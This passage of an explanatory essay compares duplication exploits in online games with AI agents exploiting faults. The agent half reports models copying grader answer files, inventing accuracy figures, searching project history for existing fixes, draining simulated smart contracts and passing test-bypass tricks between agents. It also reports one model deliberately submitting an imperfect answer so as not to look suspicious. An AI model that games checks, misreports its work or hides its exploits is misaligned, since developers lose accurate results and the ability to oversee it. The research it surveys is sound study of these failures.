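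Both results are better than the roughly 85 percent Blizzard had recovered when it first reported on Diablo III. However, Amazon published only percentages, which can account only for the duplication it knew about. The first round probably did so well because most of the duplicated wealth was still in the dupers' own accounts, and the ban on transfers kept it there.

### Letting sinks absorb the rest

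The Star Wars Galaxies team removed trillions of credits from dupers' holding accounts and from middlemen, but did not try to trace every remaining credit. The game was already destroying more money than it created, so the team let the total fall to a level it was comfortable with. Suppose 300 million duplicated credits are still in circulation, and the game creates 10 million credits a day and destroys 12 million. The excess would be gone after 300 ÷ 2 = 150 days.

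Draining duplicated money through ordinary charges requires no investigation, and operators don't have to confiscate items. Ultima Online's designers had struggled to drain extra gold with blue armour and hair dye, whereas Star Wars Galaxies already charged for vehicle maintenance, player cities and insurance. However, honest players pay these charges too, while a duper who has stopped playing and holds a billion credits may pay very little. Koster noted that a few players held most of the money and the richest had billions, so ordinary charges could take a long time to drain the largest hoards. He did not report how long the deficit lasted or whether prices fell.

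### Bans, bonfires and warnings

Ultima Online's registry revealed several duping rings on different servers. The rings worked separately but had developed the same business, with houses full of copied items, computer-run vendors to sell them and buyers who paid real money for the gold. Cotten and the community manager, Adida, wrote a script that deleted a house and everything in it, filled the space with black rubble and permanent fires, and put a straw figure labelled "An Effigy of a Traitor" in the middle. They banned the dupers just before each server came back from maintenance, so nobody could log in with another character and save the goods. Then they used the script to destroy dozens of houses, one by one.

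Cotten wrote, "It felt fantastic! And we were told not to do it again." Senior management had barely approved the plan. According to Ultima Codex, managers at Origin and its parent company, EA, had already restrained some of the team's wilder proposals. The fires also freed some of the best building land in the game, and players competed for it.

Embark used graded penalties in ARC Raiders. In February 2026 it issued warnings and bans and removed coins after players duplicated expensive weapons and gave themselves endless grenades. PC Games' *ARC Raiders räumt die Tresore von Cheatern leer* (2026) reports that in June Embark promised "strict measures" and said it would use Denuvo, a commercial anti-cheat program, to detect exploits sooner. After the July repair, Embark suspended players whose duplication had seriously affected the economy or other people's games, and warned milder offenders.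 It deleted the duplicated coins and items of both groups.

For players who sell duplicated goods, losing the goods matters more than being banned. Suppose a new account costs $40 and a duper sells $2,000 worth of copied gold before the operator notices. Replacing the banned account costs the duper 2 percent of the proceeds, whereas a ban before the sale would have cost the whole $2,000. Amazon made replacement accounts less useful to coin sellers by blocking trade for characters below level 10 and for accounts less than 72 hours old.

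There is little evidence that bans deter people. Sony banned more than 700 EverQuest II accounts in April 2005 and had a major outbreak of duplication in August. Embark banned dupers in February 2026 and was banning more of them in July. Many more players might have cheated this way without the earlier bans, but nobody can tell from these cases. GamesRadar+'s *Embark promises to get stricter with Arc Raiders bans* reports that by October, Embark had decided to give cheats in general "no second chances". Embark also said that it was making it harder for banned players to return with new accounts, and that it sometimes kept quiet about its methods to avoid warning cheats of changes.

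### Players who didn't know

Duplicated goods are mostly made for sale, so many end up with honest buyers. Cotten wanted to delete every copy his registry had found, but management and customer service thought this would hurt too many players. It would have affected hundreds or thousands on each server, and the team feared that many would quietly quit.

Customer service also asked how many duplicated items should get a player banned. Any number would have been unfair to somebody, since an honest collector might have bought twenty copies and a duper might have just sold nearly all of theirs. The team instead judged players by their behaviour and punished those running a duping business.

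In New World, a company's governor could duplicate coins by accident while upgrading the town, which is part of the governor's job, and some governors feared that Amazon would ban them for it. Amazon took back the coins from companies that had triggered the bug by accident but threatened action only against those that had "egregiously exploited" it. It left a small number of duplicated items with players who had stumbled on a bug but had not taken advantage of it.

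Embark was less lenient. According to GamesRadar+'s *Embark slaps Arc Raiders dupers with bans and drains their vaults*, players who had unknowingly received a few items from a duper might get a warning, and so might players who had deliberately used the glitch but gained little. Guilty and innocent people could therefore receive the same penalty. Excusing everyone who claims ignorance would also be a problem, because a duper can pass goods to a friend who then claims not to know where they came from.

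Letting buyers keep copied items spares them a loss but makes the items less rare for other owners. Deleting the copies makes the buyers bear the loss from someone else's fraud. An operator could delete a copied sword and refund the buyer, which is fair to both groups if the refund comes from the duper's account. If the duper has already sold the gold for dollars, the operator has to create new gold for the refund, which adds to the money supply.

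### Rewarding people who report

A player who discovers an exploit has little reason to report it, because keeping quiet is profitable and a report may go unread or even get the player into trouble. Manfred was banned from Ultima Online after reporting a bug. ARC Raiders players pointed out that spreading a duplication exploit would probably get it fixed sooner, because Embark would give it higher priority. New World players had posted warnings and videos before Amazon acted, and PC Gamer suggested that the company review how it dealt with people trying to warn it.

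A reward for reporting exploits would at least compensate honest players for their trouble. It probably wouldn't persuade a professional who can make thousands of dollars a month, but it might persuade someone who knows the professional's secret. Players also need to know that reporting won't get them banned. Some New World players advised others to contact support immediately after triggering the upgrade bug, mainly to prove that they weren't hiding anything.

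Protection for players who report exploits needs conditions, because otherwise a player could use an exploit for weeks and confess just before getting caught. Five EVE players did roughly this in 2012, and CCP spared them but confiscated their profits. If players must give up everything they earned before reporting, they gain nothing by waiting.

### Which measures worked best

Only changing the code removed a fault. The other measures reduced the damage or discouraged people from trying again. The table lists them in rough order of usefulness.

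| Measure | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the code | Removes the fault | May leave the same weakness in another feature |
| Closing trade or locking accounts | Keeps the money from spreading | Stops honest players from trading and can expose new faults |
| Tracing and deleting the goods | Removes most of the excess | Needs good records and may hurt innocent buyers |
| Full rollback | Removes all of the excess created since the save | Erases everyone's progress |
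| Running a deficit | Slowly removes what tracing has missed | Honest players pay too |
| Bans and warnings | May deter others | Professionals can open new accounts |

The table omits player reports and alarms because they do nothing on their own, but how well the other measures work depends largely on them. Sony could trace most of EverQuest II's extra money in a weekend because it began tracing within about a day. By the time Cotten's registry was ready, Ultima Online's copies had spread to so many honest players that the company left the copies alone.

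Full rollback would rank higher for an exploit caught within minutes. Bans would rank higher if they always came before the duper had sold anything, because they would then remove the money as well as the player. Repair still ranks first in either case, because until the fault is fixed, players can create money faster than the operator can trace it.

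## Whether AI agents find and use the same kinds of fault

AI agents have created money from nothing at least once, in a simulation where researchers had told them to look for faults. More often they raise a score by exploiting a bug in an old video game, copying an answer left in by mistake, or finding a gap in the rules. Some of these tricks work much like gold duplication, while others have almost nothing in common with it.

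### Creating tokens on a blockchain

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Many contracts issue their own currency, called a token, which people buy and sell. Unlike most game code, a contract's code is public, so anybody can search it for mistakes.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could take money from such contracts. They used simulated copies of blockchains, so no real money was at risk. Each agent received a contract's code, tools for writing and testing programs, and up to an hour to produce a program that increased the agent's balance. In October 2025, the researchers tested agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts that had no known faults and had been public for at most about six months.

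Both agents found two faults, one of which created money. That fault was in a contract that paid its token holders a share of every transaction and had a function to estimate their earnings. The function should only have done a calculation, but it also added tokens to the balance of whoever used it. An agent used it repeatedly, then sold the tokens for about $2,500 in the simulation. It stopped at the most profitable amount, presumably because selling more would have pushed the price down. Manfred had the same problem with his gold in Dark Age of Camelot.

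This is duplication in the full sense, because the tokens didn't come from any intended source of currency. It most resembles the town upgrades in New World, which paid a company each time somebody pressed the upgrade button. In both cases, the player or agent could repeat an action that should never have increased a balance.

The other fault let the agent take money that already existed. The contract collected trading fees for people who had launched tokens. If someone had not specified where to send their fees, the contract accepted any address that came with a withdrawal request. A game server makes the same mistake when it accepts a price from the player's computer. Four days after the agents found this fault, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

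GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per contract, and the two exploits brought in $3,694, for a profit of $218, or $109 per exploit. Neither exploit alone would have paid for the scan. In June, however, when more money was available to buy the tokens, the duplication fault could have brought in nearly $19,000, more than five times that cost.

Xiao and colleagues also tested ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together the models exploited 207 of them. On one problem, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus attacked every pool of money that had the same weakness.

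The study shows that agents can find this kind of fault when asked, but it provides little evidence about whether they would look for one unprompted. The agents found two faults in 2,849 contracts, and the scan doesn't show how many they missed. Both models in the scan are now more than a year old, so current agents would probably find more.

### Bugs in video games

Agents trained by reinforcement learning don't need such instructions, because they try so many actions that they run into bugs by accident. Researchers have seen this repeatedly in Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure. They use the game to test exploration because its rewards are rare.

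*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in one room of each level. If the agent jumps from a rope and touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. Another key later appears in the first room, so the agent can fetch it and collect the points again. Like the bug in Diablo III's auctions, this one produces a profit and can be repeated without limit.

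An earlier search algorithm, which returned to promising positions and explored from there, found a different bug. This bug let the player stay in a room full of treasure indefinitely instead of moving to the next level. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that the highest-scoring route used it in 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level. In *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018), a trained agent averaged about 27,000 points but occasionally exploited a previously unreported bug, once scoring 804,900. Both papers exclude the inflated scores from their averages.

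The game also had a number overflow, which hurt the agent. *First return, then explore* (2020) explains that the score starts again from zero when it passes 1 million. The training software treated this as a loss of 1 million points. If the agent had 999,000 points and earned 2,000 more, the screen would show 1,000. A reward calculated from the change in score would be 1,000 − 999,000 = −998,000, so training would make the actions that earned the points less likely.

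The overflow in Montezuma's Revenge had gone unnoticed because no earlier agent had scored highly enough to trigger it. Once the researchers fixed it, their algorithm scored well above the human record of 1.2 million. A similar fault in EverQuest's bazaar hurt its most successful sellers.

Electronic Arts has deliberately trained agents to find exploits. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The agent used the same controls as a human player, and the researchers slowed and smoothed its actions so that it could not rely on superhuman reflexes.

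The researchers first trained 20 agents separately. Nine learned a snapshot from the left and eleven a backhand from the right. Each had found a very good shot and had no reason to look for another. The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for using the same type of shot as an earlier agent from within two metres. Thirty rounds took 48 hours on one computer, and 19 of the agents found a new strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time.

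When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in hours-long sessions. The agents had been playing an outdated version, from which the developers had not yet removed these exploits. Fuchs and colleagues did not say which strategies they were, to avoid helping players.

The exploits in the hockey game rely on a goalie that defends badly against certain shots. The game still counts each goal correctly, so none of the software faults behind currency duplication applies. A person has to decide whether a shot is an exploit or just good hockey. The search can also miss exploits. Two series of agents found partly different strategies, so an exploit may not reappear after a repair even if the repair didn't work. Some agents scored without shooting, and the researchers' software didn't record this at first because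 it stored only shots.

### Forged reports and leftover answers

Language models that write code and use other software encounter faults more like those in game servers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as searching server logs, reconstructing damaged data and speeding up slow programs. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman's software logged every command the agent ran and every file it opened, then searched the logs for six kinds of exploit.

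In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. It searched the task folder, found a file of answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two steps. Ultima Online's dupers also relied on something the software should have removed, but they gained a second chest, while o3 only saved itself some work.

In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction program and report how accurate it was. The submission checker only looked for three numbers in the report and a program file. The agent read the checker's code, made up plausible numbers and handed in an empty file. The fault closely matches the trusted client in online games, since the checker accepted figures it should have calculated itself.

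Exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (95 percent confidence interval 10.0 to 18.5). DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and initial training, had a rate of only 0.6 percent (0.1 to 2.6). V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning.

The gap is convincing, but its cause is less certain. The two models differ in all of their later training, so Thaman calls the comparison observational. The breakdown by type of task is also doubtful. Each model attempted ten six-step versions of each type, so a single exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7 percent. The rates reported for V3 are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent for every type, so they can't come from simple counts. Among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those that rely more on reinforcement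 learning for reasoning also have higher exploit rates, but they differ in many other ways too.

Harder tasks increased the rate of cheating for all 13 models. Thaman gave the agents more data, tighter limits and extra distractions but left the available exploits unchanged. Successful honest attempts took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8 percent. Sonnet's increase is too small to mean much by itself, but the consistent rise across models suggests that agents are more likely to cheat when the honest work takes longer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

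### Searching a project's history

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, which stores its current and past versions. To create a coding task, researchers often find a bug that somebody has already fixed, return the project to the version before the fix, and ask an agent to fix the bug. But Git, the most common repository software, does not automatically delete the later versions, so the original fix stays on the disk unless the researchers remove it. An operator would make the same mistake by restoring one of Ultima Online's servers to an old save while leaving a chest on the other.

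Agents have used these leftovers during training. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training agents on several kinds of task, reports that models obtained rewards by finding repairs in the project's history or copying code from elsewhere on the disk. In one training environment, a model copied the required code from a folder of previously built files. In an evaluation, a model looked up the original repair, changed the function to match and checked the result. The researchers then removed the leftovers.

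*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested whether models would search for such leftovers even when there were none. Gui chose 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system, deleted all later versions from the repositories, and blocked the internet. Gui then ran eight models three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline.

Nearly every model looked for an existing answer. On a task about Linux networking, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the original fix might still be in the repository. It searched the history and Git's internal storage, then tried to connect to the internet and looked for another copy of Linux on the disk. When all this failed, it settled on its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that a fix existed for one of its tasks and tried to download it.

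None of these attempts could succeed, so the study measures what models tried to do rather than how often they gained anything. On two of the easier tasks, no model made an attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 made only one suspicious search, for installed software, and Gui considered it a normal part of that task. Other searches may also have been innocent, since programmers have good reasons to look through system folders. Gui selected the tasks for their difficulty, so models probably search less often in ordinary work.

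### Faults planted by researchers

Faults are easier to count when researchers plant them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added faults to 21 text games and wrote software that recorded whenever an agent used one. In 13 games, they hid a file containing the solution. In five, they introduced a bug and let the agent read the faulty code. In eight two-player games, they let the agent read or change the opponent's private instructions.

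The planted bugs mostly match the unchecked limits in online games. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The altered game did not enforce this rule properly. A stack of n disks normally takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, but without the rule the player can move all the disks above the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, and put the others back on top in 2n − 1. For seven disks, that is 13 moves instead of 127. An altered version of Wordle, in which players guess a five-letter word, accepted shorter guesses and filled in the missing letters correctly.

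Roth and colleagues ran 12 models through five series of three games in each environment and counted the series in which a model used a fault at least once. Models used the planted bugs in 34.8 percent of series and read the hidden solutions in 12.7 percent. The average across all four types of fault was 17.2 percent.

How often a model used one fault did not predict how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited the bugs in 28 percent of series. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs in only 8 percent but read its opponent's instructions in 34 percent. Each model played only 25 series with the bugs, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

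In further experiments with five models, harder puzzles generally led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Three of the models then played series of ten Wordle games in which they remembered the earlier games. Once a model had read the hidden answer in one game, it nearly always did so again. The other two models never read it in this setup.

The repetition suggests that at least some of the hacking was deliberate, and models sometimes acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. But Roth and colleagues point out that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak model may make an illegal move by mistake. The rates also depend on how easy the researchers made the faults to find, and they don't show how often agents would come across such faults in ordinary software.

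### Loopholes in written rules

Laws and company policies can have loopholes without involving software. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) created SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained invented loopholes, and the last 20 moved those invented loopholes into fictional worlds.

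The model being trained read the rules and the scoring system, then wrote a plan. A second model worked out what the plan would achieve and gave it a score, which determined the reward. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers' system added a rule against it. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but a plan that broke an added rule earned nothing and one that beat the previous best score earned extra, so the model, like the hockey agents, had to keep finding something new.

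For comparison, Liu and colleagues gave the same model an equal number of attempts without further training. The table shows the percentage of the known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of plans | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated attempts with the added rules | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Combining and varying earlier plans | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
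| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Of the methods tested, reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations, and about 91 percent of the strategies it found there matched a real amendment. But simply asking the model for a large batch of plans found only 7.5 percentage points fewer loopholes, and it did better than reinforcement learning in the fictional worlds, so much of the ability was already in the model before training. The model may have read about some of the real loopholes, because they were publicly documented.

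In a setting about air fares, the trained model generated a plan to buy a ticket with a stopover in the traveller's actual destination if that was cheaper than a direct flight. The plan included taking only hand luggage and leaving out the frequent flyer number. This one plan matched nine of the ten amendments the researchers had removed.

No software fault in the game record corresponds to this. The closest case is EVE Online's faction-warfare scheme, in which players studied a formula and found a profitable way to follow it. Closing loopholes had a similarly limited effect. When Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the settings, the model was still finding new loopholes at the end. Later plans often reused an old method but described it in words that complied with the added rules.

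The simulation is much simpler than a real institution, and it uses another language model to interpret plans and calculate results. Human reviewers accepted about 90 percent of that model's interpretations in a sample. They also agreed with 93 of 100 of its judgements about whether a strategy matched an amendment.

### Faults that recur

Researchers have found similar faults in many other projects. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved.

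In one reported case, an AI agent came close to duplicating goods. OpenAI trained it to play Minecraft and rewarded it for obtaining items such as a crafting table, which players need for making better tools. The agent learned to select an item in the recipe book and close its inventory at the right moment, so that the item appeared there without using up any materials. The reward function counted the item as crafted, although the game did not. As in the duplication exploits, two records differed and the agent profited from the wrong one. However, the crafting table it obtained this way was useless for making a pickaxe, whereas the cloned chests in Ultima Online worked.

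In NetHack, a dungeon game, another agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded 40 percent of the time without making the journey, by killing and eating a yellow mold that caused hallucinations. The hallucinations made nearby monsters look like other characters, sometimes including the Oracle. The grader checked only what the screen showed, not the game's underlying state, much as a faulty server accepts a client's data without verifying it.

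Agents also commonly exploit faulty faucets. In StarCraft II, agents earned rewards for damaging enemies, even those with shields that grew back, so they let the shields recover and attacked again, much as the CoastRunners boat waited for its targets to reappear. In other StarCraft experiments, agents ran outside the area where they had control, and the game's own computer player took over and fought for them. This trick has no real counterpart among the currency exploits.

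At least one system changed the record its grader relied on. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems. One of its programs found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed that answer to one that was easier to match. A player who could edit the operator's price list would have a similar advantage.

| Pattern in games | Closest examples among agents | Main difference |
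|---|---|---|
| Trust in the client | Made-up accuracy figures, the hallucinated Oracle | The agent gains a score and no goods |
| Leftover state | Answer files, repairs in a project's history | The agent copies information |
| Unchecked limit | Illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi | Researchers planted the fault |
| Number overflow | The score in Montezuma's Revenge | The fault lowered the reward |
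| Badly set faucet | Regenerating shields, gaps in regulations | None that matters |
| No clear match | Hockey shots, handing control to the computer player | |

Dharna and colleagues chose their accounts for being surprising, so nobody can use them to estimate how often each fault occurs. The accounts do show that the same patterns appear with very different methods, from simple trial and error to large language models. The researchers also warn against assuming that an environment is safe because earlier agents found no faults in it. For example, previous algorithms had played NetHack without discovering the trick with the mold.

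### Learned in training or worked out during the task

The hockey, Minecraft, NetHack and StarCraft agents learned their tricks in training. Such an agent normally has to stumble on a fault before training can reinforce exploiting it, so its chances of finding one rise with the number of attempts, as they do for a game's players.

The agents that scanned smart contracts worked out their exploits during the task by reading the code, as R1-Zero did with the submission checker. A model that can read code may find faults that an agent would almost never trigger by accident. Diablo III's overflow, for example, paid out only when somebody cancelled an enormous auction. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do this, but the result is fairly easy to predict from the code.

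Training might also teach a general habit of looking for shortcuts, which the model then applies to faults it has never seen. Gui believes the models searched through clean repositories because they had learned in earlier training that answers were often left behind. *Maco-RL* shows that such training environments exist and that models earn rewards in them. But Gui did not have access to the training of the eight models, and a model could also have learned from ordinary programmers that a project's history is a good place to look.

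SocioHack provides more direct evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the real regulations, then tested it on the invented and fictional ones. At its best stage of training, it found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes there than models trained on those settings directly. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the researchers picked the best of several stages to report. Still, the model had evidently learned something about finding loopholes in general. Researchers could test Gui's explanation in the same way by training one copy of a model in repositories with leftover answers and another in clean ones, then comparing how often each looks for answers in a repository that has none.

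## How far the comparison between players and agents holds

The argument from game players to AI agents has four premises. Players and agents both push up a number that a computer records. With enough attempts, somebody finds even a rare fault. Whoever finds the fault exploits it again on a larger scale. The method then spreads to others. Players mostly fit all four premises, but agents fit some better than others.

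### Wanting money and being trained by reward

A player who duplicates gold wants the gold, or at least what it buys. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argued that agents don't generally want reward in this way. Reward changes an agent to make certain behaviour more likely, but the agent need not care about reward or even know that it exists.

Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the AI was computing at the time, which was mostly about rubbish. The AI may later learn how the button works, but pressing it would only make the AI more likely to press it again, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. Turner also rejected the argument that training must produce agents that want reward because training favours the agents that get the most reward. Evolution favoured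 humans who passed on their genes, but it did not produce people who care mainly about doing so.

Language models have since become notorious for reward hacking, and people asked Turner whether this proved the essay wrong. Turner replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that nearly all of these hacks are unintended ways to complete a task, such as writing the expected answers into a program. Few models have gone after the reward itself. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude changed its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner withdrew an original argument that assumed an agent's goals would form before it knew what reward was. A language model has already read about reward when its reinforcement learning begins.

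Some readers of Turner's reply were not fully convinced. One thought that models such as o3 do want to "solve the task", but that their idea of solving it is closer to the scoring than to what people intended. Another mentioned an AI that was supposed to reduce a program's running time and instead made the timer show zero, and doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between gaming a task and tampering with a reward.

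*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a model follows its grader. The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader by further training two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. The researchers used training rather than stating these preferences in the instructions because the model might have disbelieved the instructions or recognised a test.

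Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The researchers used versions of o3 without safety training, saved early and late in its reinforcement learning. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. The early version's figures were 40 and 24 percent. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. On average across 14 coding tests, the late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training.

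These results don't refute Turner, who was writing about agents that would take the reward and leave the task undone, whereas the late version of o3 broke its promise in order to finish the task. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model pleases its grader as an end in itself or for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. But o3's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, and more strongly after more training. OpenAI reports that partly trained versions of several leading models also reason about what a grader will reward without special prompting.

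The first premise therefore holds if it means only that training pushes the number up. Many exploits in games don't require more than that. For example, some New World governors accidentally duplicated coins in their treasuries while trying to upgrade their towns.

Motives matter more after an exploit is patched. A player who wants gold gives up the patched exploit and looks for another. An agent that has only learned a habit may keep trying the old exploit, which is one explanation for the models that searched Gui's clean repositories for answers. An agent that tracks what its grader rewards would behave more like the player.

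### How many attempts it takes

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of finding a fault, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that N attempts all miss it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and N is one million, the chance of finding the fault at least once is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. A million attempts find the fault once on average, but some sets of a million find it two or three times, so others don't find it at all. With three million attempts, the chance is 95 percent.

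In training, however, p changes. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent tries, and as the agent settles on a method that works, it tries fewer alternatives. Turner pointed out that a capable agent in the real world would not try every action even once, because some would kill it. Suppose p starts at one in a million and halves after every 100,000 attempts. The expected number of discoveries is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. The chance of ever finding the fault is at most about 18 percent, however long training continues.

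Language models can partly make up for this because their training data includes a great deal of text about software and how it fails. If that training leads a model to try a trick once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 63 percent chance of trying the trick at least once in a thousand attempts. An agent acting at random, with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt, would need a million attempts to have the same chance.

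Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for reward hacking in models that had not been trained on the task. They converted a set of small grid games from 2017 into text. Some of these games keep two scores, an observed reward for the agent and a hidden one that measures what the designers want. Four models played 100 episodes of each game, with at most 50 moves per episode. The instructions showed the grid, identified the agent and listed the possible moves, but did not explain the goal.

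In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a square where the agent loses points only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can water the plants or use a bucket that makes them all look watered. Boat Race simplifies the CoastRunners problem and rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction.

| Game | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
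| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow tile. It continued after describing this back-and-forth movement in its reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that hacking can appear without training on the task, but some of these results could come from models misunderstanding the task. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, whereas a model trying to cheat would have taken it only when the supervisor was away. Good behaviour could also be accidental. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the shutdown square for something to collect and walked into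 it.

To check whether the missing goal explained the results, the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still less than half of what the Thinking model earned with no stated goal. This suggests that the missing goal was only part of the problem, but they tested this with only one model in one game.

They then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. None had shown a comparable gap between the two scores before training. In Boat Race, all four learned to step back and forth on one tile. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned slightly more observed reward than this by racing properly, but the trained models never tried a full lap, so training could not reinforce one.

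Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to make the models explore more. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt to consider unexplored areas only delayed the same result, and a longer memory of past moves made no difference. A small incentive for randomness changed little, and one ten times larger made the models write nonsense. The largest model did somewhat better in Absent Supervisor. Its hidden reward rose to about 25 while its observed reward reached about 40, but the researchers ran out of money before its training finished.

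Prior knowledge therefore seems to help agents find easy exploits and may make them less likely to find rare ones. A hundred thousand copies of one agent tend to try the same things because they lack the varied habits and interests of a hundred thousand players. The hockey agents also tended to try the same things until the researchers started rewarding new kinds of shot.

### Repeating an exploit

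Players who find a profitable exploit usually use it again, and EVE Online's reactor owners built more starbases to use theirs more. An agent doesn't have to remember that an exploit worked or decide to repeat it, because the training algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely.

Unlike gold, though, reward often has a maximum. A player who has duplicated a billion coins can go on to duplicate more, but an agent whose program passes its tests gets a reward of 1, the most it can get for that task. It can get more reward only by using the exploit on other tasks. CoastRunners is an exception because its score has no obvious limit.

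An agent may also limit how far it uses an exploit. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests in which a model gained access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Manfred sold his duplicated gold with similar restraint.

Reward doesn't lose value as more agents earn it, either. EVE's exploiters eventually pushed down the price of their own materials, but a hacked test gives a reward of 1 the first time and the millionth time, so repetition doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to continue.

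When training compares each attempt with the average, the strength of the training signal depends on how many attempts use the trick. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If nine out of ten attempts use the trick and pass, and the tenth is an honest attempt that fails, the average is 0.9. Each attempt that used the trick is 0.1 above average and the honest one is 0.9 below it, so training strongly discourages the honest approach. If all ten attempts use the trick and pass, they all equal the average, and training neither strengthens nor weakens the trick.

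An agent can learn to pursue a poor result if the alternatives are worse. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's games, an agent has to cross an island to reach a goal without falling into the water. Every move loses the agent a point, and both the goal and the water end the game. The smaller models learned to head for the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, and falling in early lost them fewer points than wandering around.

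*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents adopted known tricks during training on programming problems. The researchers trained four small models on documents about how test software works, then gave them 500 steps of reinforcement learning. The tests had three known weaknesses. A program could stop the test run early and report success, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a settings file that makes failed tests appear as passes.

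The researchers also ran a stricter test, not used in training, that blocked all three tricks. For all four models, the pass rate on the ordinary tests rose above the pass rate on the strict test, mostly because of the tricks. Each model came to rely mainly on one trick.

### Exploits passed between agents

Ultima Online's players could read about an exploit on a website within hours. Agents don't read such sites during training, but they increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. Hu and colleagues used two of their trained models as sources, one that relied on the settings file and one that stopped the tests early. They showed 3, 5 or 10 of a source's passing programs to another model, which then wrote code for a different problem, so it could copy the trick but not the answer.

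The researchers counted a hack only if the code contained one of the three tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict one. They tested 14 models, and the table shows the percentage of programs with a confirmed hack for six of them.

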